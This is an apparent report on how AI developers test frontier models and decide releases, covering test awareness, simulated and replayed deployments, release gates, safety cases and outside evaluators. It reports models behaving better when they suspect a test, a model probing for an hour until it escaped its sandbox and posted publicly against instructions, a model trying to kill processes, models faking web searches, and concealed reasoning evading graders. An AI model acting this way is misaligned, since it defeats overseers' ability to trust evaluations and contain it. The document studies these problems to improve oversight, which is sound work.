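A model's ability to recognise tests matters mainly if it changes the model's behaviour. The best evidence that it does comes from experiments that alter the model's reasoning. Hobbhahn reports that when Apollo and OpenAI deleted remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning, covert misbehaviour increased, and when they inserted such remarks, it decreased. The effect was clear but partial, perhaps because the model could still suspect a test after the remarks were deleted. Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When it suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned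 tests less often and misbehaved more.

A test can be misleading whenever a model notices tests more often than it notices real use. If it misbehaves at rate $m_a$ when it thinks someone is testing it and at rate $m_u$ otherwise, and if it has that thought in a share $w$ of runs, its overall rate is

$$m = w\,m_a + (1 - w)\,m_u$$

Suppose a model misbehaves 7% of the time when it suspects a test ($m_a$) and 34% of the time when it does not ($m_u$). If it suspects a test in 80% of test runs and 5% of real uses, it will misbehave in about 12% of test runs and about 33% of real uses.

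The shares are invented, but the two rates come from a real model. The pseudonymous researcher peralice put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in a scenario that tempted it to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, November 2026). It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The post describes a couple of days' work on one scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative. Telling a model about a test is also different from letting it notice one. But Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with a weak grader, which suggests that its good results elsewhere came partly from recognising traps.

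Older models can show the same tendency. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli describes an Indian study of ten models that were asked to follow a rule at the expense of some value, such as sympathy. Telling the models that someone might monitor their answers changed how often they complied by 5 to 50 percentage points.

Models do not always behave better in tests than in real use, so testers cannot correct their results by assuming that they do. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

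The model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have been what mattered. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, presumably because it took the warning for an attacker's trick. The real cases matched the test only approximately, and the more confusing test cases may have produced both the wrong guesses and the failures. Even so, the result suggests that a single "awareness rate" is not very informative. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues for reporting what models think a test is for, since different beliefs affect behaviour differently.

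### Building a more convincing imitation

One remedy is to make the sandbox harder to distinguish from real work. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried this with about 120,000 records of the company's own staff using its programming agent. A second language model played the part of the outside world: when the agent ran a command, this simulator invented the response. OpenAI then showed another model one real continuation and one simulated one and asked which was real. The simulated version won only 11.6% of the time at first, but 49.5% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would choose it, once the simulator had four things:

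- the original record, so that it could repeat real responses, including real failures;
- a copy of the code as it stood on the day;
- a database of past commands and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

The last item partly reopens the sandbox's boundary. Only the simulator has the outside connection, but it acts on requests that the tested model writes, and those requests could carry messages out. For a hacking test, a tester should give up that item and accept a slightly worse imitation.

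The judge in this experiment was GPT-5.4, and a stronger model might notice more. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that an environment that convinces one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Accurate details do not always convince a model either. Hobbhahn recalls a test that mentioned a successor to OpenAI's o4-mini. The model refused to believe that the successor existed, and Apollo had to rewrite the scenario to fit the model's mistaken beliefs. Making scenarios believable is now a separate stage of the work, and an outside tester with a short evaluation window may not have time for it.

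### Replaying real conversations

Testers can reuse real conversations instead of inventing scenarios. Williams and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An automatic grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how often each would occur after release. Once the model was released, OpenAI ran the same grader on real traffic to check the forecasts. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations and four models.

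OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 rarely recognised replays as tests. The model classed 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of every type of traditional test. Where the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

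For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Replay did better mainly where there had been a large change, which is when a developer most needs a warning. Replay's worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums and pretends to have searched for something. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and then found 35.2, about 21 times as many. OpenAI blames the error on differences between the replay software and the real product, which engineers can fix.

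Some limits of replay are harder to remove. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000, and a catastrophe could be far rarer than that. Old conversations also contain few requests that only a more capable model could fulfil. Outsiders lack the data, but they can run a rough independent check with WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, although using it increased the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Replay therefore suits everyday misbehaviour in a product that already has many users, but provides little evidence about whether a model could break into a power station.

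In ordinary software engineering, developers can run replays with little computing capacity and without endangering the live service. *FIRE* describes separate groups of machines that process billions of replayed requests a day using less than 1% of the capacity that serves real users. Programs on them failed more than 200,000 times in 90 days without directly affecting the machines serving real users. An agent would need a much stronger boundary than these programs did.

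### Releasing to a few users and watching

The remaining remedy is to let a limited group use the model and observe what happens. This gives direct evidence of whether sandbox results hold outside the sandbox, which is the hardest evidence to get from sandbox tests. Little evidence has been published on how well this works for frontier models.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a milder case at the bank Nubank, which tests customer-service agents in simulation before customers use them. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes and has caught failed tool calls and a badly configured server. The tools return invented data, so the simulation cannot show what an action would do to a real account. Nubank uses it to discard bad candidates and makes its final decisions from results with live customers.

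OpenAI discovered the 21-fold error in its forecasts only by measuring real traffic, which indirectly supports monitoring models after release. A short trial may also mislead. Williams and colleagues found that a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more over the life of a single model than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the product. A quiet first fortnight may therefore not represent the following months, and a small group of chosen users will probably make fewer strange or hostile requests than the public.

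Misbehaviour can also go undetected in real use. OpenAI warns that its graders rely on readable reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, so a model that concealed its reasoning could seem better behaved than it is, both in real use and in tests.

The main problem with a limited release is that it exposes real people to whatever the sandbox missed. That is acceptable for a bank's clumsy customer-service agent, because the bank can correct its mistakes. But a limited release is a poor way to learn whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon, because even one success would be unacceptable. Developers that publish their models' weights can't use a limited release at all, because nobody can recall the copies.

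## How test results decide whether a model is released

Developers usually have incomplete evidence when they decide whether to release a model. Their choice is much like that of the online shop's owner, who can give the repair agent the real code, pay for more tests or turn the agent down. With a release gate, the developer decides before the results are in which ones will hold the model back. If it waited until it had the results and the launch date was close, its staff would be tempted to treat whatever they had found as good enough.

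### The parts of a gate

To set up a gate, a developer has to specify what testers measure, the threshold, what happens when a model crosses it, who decides, and how someone can reverse the decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers all five. For High capability in hacking, the rules are roughly these:

| Part | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Automated tests of a version that almost never refuses, with the best available scaffolds, and slower expert studies where needed |
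| Threshold | The model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful software flaws |
| Action | Protect the weights, add safeguards against misuse before external release, and add safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Decision | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides |
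| Reversal | The board of directors can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review it |

The threshold is written in words, but automated tests produce numbers, so OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores suggesting that a model may have reached the level described. If a model scores higher, the advisory group can accept that it has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a test by outside experts. If it scores lower, the group may investigate no further. The automated tests therefore largely decide which models get a deep dive, and a dangerous model that scores low because of poor elicitation may never get the closer look that would have revealed the mistake. It makes sense to set the indicative thresholds low, since an unnecessary deep dive wastes only time and money.

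OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model deliberately underperforms, it plans either to find a way around that or to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

Staff also have to be able to carry out the action without first arguing about it. When an OpenAI model got around its internet restrictions in September 2026, the monitoring system raised an alert, and a human reviewer acknowledged it. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

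The advisory group cannot block a release. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them, so the person with the final say on safety is also responsible for the company's commercial results. The board can overrule that person, but only if it or its committee hears about a problem in time.

### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

A capability gate depends on the most a model can do. A safeguards gate depends on whether the protections hold when somebody attacks them, and a behaviour gate on what the model does when nobody is trying to misuse it. Three invented models show how the results can differ:

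| Model | Capability | Safeguards | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak model that often lies about its work | Below the threshold | Little to protect | Fails |
| A skilled hacking model whose filters a patient user can get around | Above the threshold | Fails | Passes |
| The same hacking model, offered only to vetted security teams | Above the threshold | Probably passes | Passes |

A model can cross a capability threshold and still be released. At OpenAI's High level, crossing the threshold determines which safeguards the model needs. The company can then argue that the model resists misuse, that monitors will catch misuse early enough, or that only trustworthy people will have access.

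Each argument needs its own measurements. For refusals, OpenAI suggests recording how much effort a red team (people hired to attack the system) needs to get past them. For monitoring, it suggests measuring how many attacks the monitors detect and how quickly staff fix a known weakness. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on the version with safeguards, but it stopped because it considered the method flawed. A low score may show only that the model refused the questions as written, and an attacker can rephrase them.

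OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists the kinds of failure that its behaviour tests looked for in GPT-6.2, including getting around explicit restrictions, hiding obstacles from users, taking destructive actions and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of failures of this kind, rather than because of dangerous skill.

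The Preparedness Framework alone would be a poor way to decide whether a model behaves well enough to release. It requires safeguards against a misaligned model only when the model also has dangerous capabilities. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a model that regularly deceived its users about small matters could pass.

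### What a clean run of tests can show

Suppose testers give the repair agent 300 jobs and it never tampers with a check. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the jobs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ jobs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the testers cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

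The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. With 300 clean jobs, the bound is 1%. If shops use the agent ten million times, a 1% failure rate would mean 100,000 failures. The agent may fail far less often, but testers can't establish that from 300 jobs. To lower the bound to ten failures in ten million uses, they would need about three million clean jobs.

One failure in the 300 jobs would raise the bound only to about 1.6%, so treating a clean run as proof of safety and a single failure as a disaster makes little statistical sense. The failure may still reveal a fault that engineers can fix.

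After a fix, the developer will want to test again, and repeated testing can become a way to cheat, even if nobody intends it. An agent that fails 1% of jobs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 jobs without a failure. If the fixes achieve nothing and the developer repeats the whole test until the agent passes, there is about an even chance that it will pass within 14 attempts. A gate should therefore specify how many attempts the developer gets, and the record should include the failed ones.

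### Where to put the threshold

Suppose a shop could tolerate an agent that tampers once in 1,000 jobs but not one that tampers once in 100. A tester who doesn't know which kind an agent is watches it do 300 jobs. The table gives the probability of each mistake for three possible rules.

| Release the agent if it fails | False pass (the bad agent gets through) | False hold (the good agent does not) |
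|---|---|---|
| 0 times | 4.9% | 25.9% |
| At most once | 19.8% | 3.7% |
| At most twice | 42.2% | 0.4% |

Relaxing the rule prevents false holds and causes more false passes. To choose between the rules, a developer has to estimate how costly each mistake is and how likely a bad agent was in the first place. If $b$ is the probability that the agent is bad and the $C$ terms are the costs, the expected loss is

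$$L = b\,C_{\text{pass}}\,P(\text{false pass}) + (1-b)\,C_{\text{hold}}\,P(\text{false hold})$$

If one agent in ten is bad, allowing no test failures is better than allowing one only if releasing a bad agent does more than about 13 times as much harm as holding back a good one. The ratio is surely far higher when the failure is helping with a biological weapon, but it might not be when the failure is an occasional error in a refund calculation.

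More testing can reduce both kinds of mistake. If the developer runs 3,000 jobs and allows up to ten failures, the probability of each mistake falls below 0.1%, but this requires ten times as much testing.

### Rare triggers and attackers

All these figures assume that each trial is an independent sample of the work the agent will do after release. Testers often break this assumption without noticing. If they build 300 trials by running ten different jobs 30 times each, and the agent's failures depend entirely on the job, they have only ten independent trials and the bound is about 26%.

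Hidden triggers are worse, because if the warehouse robot's controller has one, a million successful trials without the trigger object don't show what it will do when the object appears. Failures after release can also share a cause. Every copy of the repair agent has the same weights, so a change to a popular software library could make thousands of copies fail on the same day. The average failure rate might still look acceptable, but nobody would have planned for so many failures at once.

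The assumption fails with attackers, who choose their requests deliberately rather than at random. Three hundred trials without a failure are barely enough to rule out a 1% failure rate. At that rate, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. Attackers also learn from each attempt. Once they find a wording that works, they can reuse and publish it, and the failure rate on that request rises from almost zero to nearly 100%.

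A release test of safeguards therefore needs to measure how much effort an attack takes, as OpenAI's red-team measure does. A result such as "skilled attackers found nothing in 500 hours" is more useful than a long list of refused prompts, though it still depends on who the attackers were. To find misbehaviour that needs no attacker, OpenAI combines fixed tests, observation of real use, and AI agents that search for failures. The company accepts that it can't test a model in every possible situation.

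### What developers have committed themselves to

OpenAI's framework requires the company to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a model rated High, but doesn't specify a maximum failure rate or a level of confidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, objects that the document isn't much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance. A developer could set numbers for refusals or monitoring fairly easily. A number for the chance of a catastrophe would be much harder to justify, and false precision would have its own dangers.

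The rule for Critical is stricter. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which it had not done when it wrote the rule. The framework requires extra safeguards during development for a model that is forecast to reach Critical but has not yet done so.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It treated the uncertain result as a reason to act, as a cautious release process should. It paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model's hacking ability before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days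 later, OpenAI said that it needed a broader approach than its current framework and would revise the framework.

The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the rival had done this, announce the change and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause makes some sense, because holding back a model achieves less when an equally dangerous one is already available. But if the rival's safeguards are weak, OpenAI's may be slightly stronger and still inadequate.

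Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found similar comparisons with competitors in several companies' rules and warned that standards could weaken collectively. They scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so developers could improve a great deal using practices that already exist.

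Under the ideal rule described by Stelling and colleagues, a developer pauses if a measure of risk reaches a certain level and a measure of the safeguards does not reach a matching level. Few commitments are that firm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the elements that developers' policies share, but Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like a pause. It was often unclear who could veto a decision. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

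These scores measure written promises, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy scored highest, partly because it described a senior officer responsible for risk, which most companies' frameworks did not mention. Anthropic has since moved to version 3.0 of the policy, so that score may also be out of date.

Google DeepMind bases its framework on "critical capability levels", which work much like OpenAI's thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safety and security measures before a model reaches one of these levels, and its risk assessment includes an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. The early measures are a sensible precaution because they provide some protection if testers discover late that a model has reached a level. In April 2026, version 3.1 of the framework added another kind of threshold, "tracked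 capability levels", in some areas of risk.

OpenAI also supplemented its Preparedness Framework in May 2026 with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published partly to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. In it, the company describes estimating the probability and severity of harm from hacking, weapons and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework has no separate category for loss of control among the capabilities it tracks.

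### Safety cases

Under a capability gate, a model can be released without extra safeguards unless tests suggest that it is dangerous. A safety case requires the developer to show that the model is safe enough, so missing evidence counts against release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development, so a developer would have to explain why it is safe to train a model further as well as to release it.

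Stelling and colleagues distinguish three common kinds of argument. Suppose the shop's owner wants assurance that the repair agent will not leak card numbers:

- An inability argument would be that the agent cannot extract the numbers even when testers instruct it to and give it every help.
- A control argument would be that the agent's machine has no route to the card database, and that a monitor would stop any attempt to create one.
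- An alignment argument would be that the agent has had many opportunities to take the numbers and has left them alone.

Inability arguments are the simplest, but they stop holding as models improve. Control arguments last longer if the boundary can contain the model. Alignment arguments are the hardest to support at present, because a model that can detect tests may behave safely only when it detects one.

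In late September 2026, about a week after one of its models in training had reached the internet, OpenAI proposed requiring such documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The review would work as follows, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

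1. The training team writes a case covering alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
3. The training team responds to the dissent.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
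5. If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, OpenAI starts a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.

The vetoes are a large change from the Preparedness Framework, under which the advisory group can only make recommendations. They make it less likely that a flawed case is approved, but more likely that a sound one is blocked. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 70% chance of spotting a fatal flaw and a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound case. If they judge independently, all three miss the flaw only 2.7% of the time, but at least one blocks a sound case 27% of the time. In practice the three would talk to one another and rely on the same evidence, so both effects would probably be smaller. All three also work for OpenAI, though the company proposes giving auditors enough access to check the case and making the leaders of each run directly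 accountable for it.

The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says developers should track how often a model recognises tests and set a limit above which it cannot progress further. This limit could be misleading if a model still suspected it was being tested but stopped saying so. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by hiding the model's reasoning from the automated graders used in training, so that training is less likely to reward a model for concealing what it thinks.

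Under the proposal, a run would also pause automatically if nobody confirmed a priority alert in time. That rule alone would not have stopped the September run, because a reviewer had confirmed the alert. Confirming an alert should therefore not count as permission to continue.

Raj reported that by November, OpenAI required every research job that runs an agent to link to an approved safety case. The protection this gives depends on how demanding the approvals are. A busy research organisation might let one general case cover hundreds of jobs that differ in ways nobody has examined.

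### Gates before public release

Requiring models to pass tests before public release would not have prevented the harm that OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July, because, as Transformer pointed out, the public never had access to those versions. In a milder case that OpenAI disclosed the same week, an unreleased model built to work alone for long periods misbehaved while the company's staff were using it.

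OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff gave a model a public challenge, to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on the company's Slack. The model instead followed the challenge's instructions to post publicly. The sandbox's block on outside access failed after the model had spent an hour looking for a weakness. Earlier models had given up, and OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this sort of persistence.

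OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. The leak was harmless because it revealed only a better training method. If the model had posted something dangerous, that would have been just as hard to undo.

OpenAI then paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions rather than each action separately. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, so OpenAI restored limited access. This reversible restriction worked reasonably well, but the evidence for lifting it was thin. The replays covered only known kinds of failure, and OpenAI itself rated every miss as low severity. In one miss, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to stop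 on its machine, and failed only because the command timed out.

OpenAI said in November that a model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. Reviewers consider whether all the protections together are enough for the model's abilities and for the systems it will be able to access. IT之家 reported that safety depends largely on sandboxes during research, but once employees connect a model to the internet and internal systems, it depends more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring for data leaks and attempts to get around restrictions.

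The arrangement deals with most of the timing problem. A model that is unsafe around the company's own systems should now fail testing before it reaches them, whether or not it is likely to become a product. However, OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, so scrutiny could vary from model to model.

A model can't be tested before it exists, so the decision to begin a training run has to be based on other evidence. In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it studied smaller ones. Smaller runs are safer and cheaper, but they may not produce the abilities that would make the large one dangerous. The developer can partly make up for this by testing checkpoints during training and continuing the run only as far as the latest results justify, though it still has to contain each checkpoint while testing it.

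On 30 November, OpenAI proposed going further and having the whole industry agree on thresholds that developers must meet before they build more powerful systems. The first would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). To compare models, OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

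$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave the token that came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a better predictor would have a lower perplexity.

Perplexity is attractive as a common measure because developers can calculate it repeatedly with little compute. But the scores need adjusting before they can be compared between models that divide text into different tokens, and reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. The release gate would also need a measure of how much of a model's misbehaviour the monitors catch. That is harder to obtain because testers can count only the misbehaviour they planted or eventually found.

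## Who has the power to stop a release

OpenAI's proposed industry-wide thresholds would need somebody to enforce them. At present, each developer mostly enforces its own. Many outsiders see a model before the public does, but very few can forbid its release. Some can only test the model and advise the developer, who may ignore them. Others can also publish their findings without the developer's permission.

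The rules behind these powers are promises, duties to report, and gates, and only a gate makes a release wait for someone's consent. A company that breaks a promise risks only its reputation. A company that fails to file a required report can face a legal penalty, but one that files can still release the model.

| Who | How they get the model | What they can do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's chief executive and board | It is theirs | Refuse to release it |
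| METR, inside Anthropic | By agreement | Publish, apart from narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, inside OpenAI | By agreement, for four months | Publish, within tighter limits |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | If the developer agrees | Advise the developer and report findings |
| The American federal AI centre | By voluntary agreement | Advise the developer and other agencies |
| The US Commerce Department | Through the federal centre | Require an export licence |
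| The European Commission | It can demand access | Require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, or face a fine |
| China's internet regulator | Before public launch | Refuse to approve the service |

### Developers' own decisions

Developers themselves ordered several of the best-known holds of 2026. OpenAI's leaders withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would hold back its newest model for six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought that without better safeguards, people were more likely to misuse the model and the model was more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of the model. Amodei said the delay could continue if he was not satisfied by January.

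No outsider ordered either hold or could have stopped the company from lifting it early. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a similar weakness, because OpenAI itself decides which risks are acceptable in the models it wants to sell. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, and to write down why it accepts the risks of the models it does deploy.

### Evaluators inside the companies

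In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools much like that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Under the terms described in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR can publish its views on the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can insist on cuts only in narrow categories it fixed in advance, such as customer data and legal advice. If METR thinks the cuts go too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what was cut.

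Other evaluators have weaker rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers. In the lowest, groups such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier when the scheme began.

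Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners report to an authority that can give the bank orders, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

METR has already criticised Anthropic in public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and how it framed its questions, faults that an outside reader could not easily have found.

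Accenture's position is more awkward. Anthropic pays the consultancy directly for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the company they assess. This seems right, because an evaluator that could lose a much larger contract has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody threatens it.

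OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* argues that they fall short of employee-level access. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

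The rule about employees matters because staff often know what the documents leave out. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Such fear would make even generous access less useful, whichever account of the dismissals is correct.

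None of these evaluators can block a release. A critical report might persuade customers or the board to ask for a delay, but only if it appears before launch. There is a reasonable case against giving evaluators a veto yet. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings tested. A veto based on such results would sometimes be wrong, and a small non-profit would have to defend it against a company with far more money and lawyers.

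### Government testers that depend on consent

America's federal AI centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By November 2026 Johnson was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change followed an executive order from President Trump telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

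The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements. The centre, then called CAISI, had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It probably sees more than most outsiders do, because developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. But in May it lacked permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and its access depended on voluntary agreements with companies.

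Britain's institute has the same problem. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute did get access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a way around its safeguards. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not properly test the final version (Transformer, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, 2026). OpenAI said its own outside testing had confirmed the fix, but a gate would have required somebody independent to confirm it before the launch.

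Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, added a second federal process. Officials must build a classified test of hacking ability and use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government up to 30 days with such a model before releasing it early to trusted partners. The process is voluntary, and Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

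The White House finished the detailed framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the measurements or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Secrecy makes sense for the hacking tasks, but not for the starting date or who makes the decision.

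### The White House accord

On 29 September leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) lists the main commitments:

- Each company monitors what its models can do, and how they behave, during training and deployment.
- An independent outsider assesses its safety practices.
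- An independent committee of the board receives the audit reports and makes sure that the company corrects any shortcomings.

The accord is voluntary and only "morally binding". The board committee could block a launch if a company gave it that right, but the published commitments only cover correcting faults. OpenAI presents its November agreements with evaluators as part of keeping its commitment to the accord. Those agreements are an early effect on testing, but they have not been shown to affect a release.

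In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to recommend a federal response. Its work includes reviewing how companies report breaches.

### How the Commerce Department took two models offline

The American government had already shown in June that it could stop a model without any law on AI testing. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Anthropic had launched the models days earlier. The company explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order covered even its own foreign employees and that it had to switch off both models for every customer. Presumably it had no reliable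 way to check millions of users' nationalities that quickly.

The government was concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, while Anthropic thought the order rested on a misunderstanding. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that the department lifted the controls after nearly three weeks of talks, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reported that neither side described the technical changes behind the decision. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the models became safer or the officials changed their minds.

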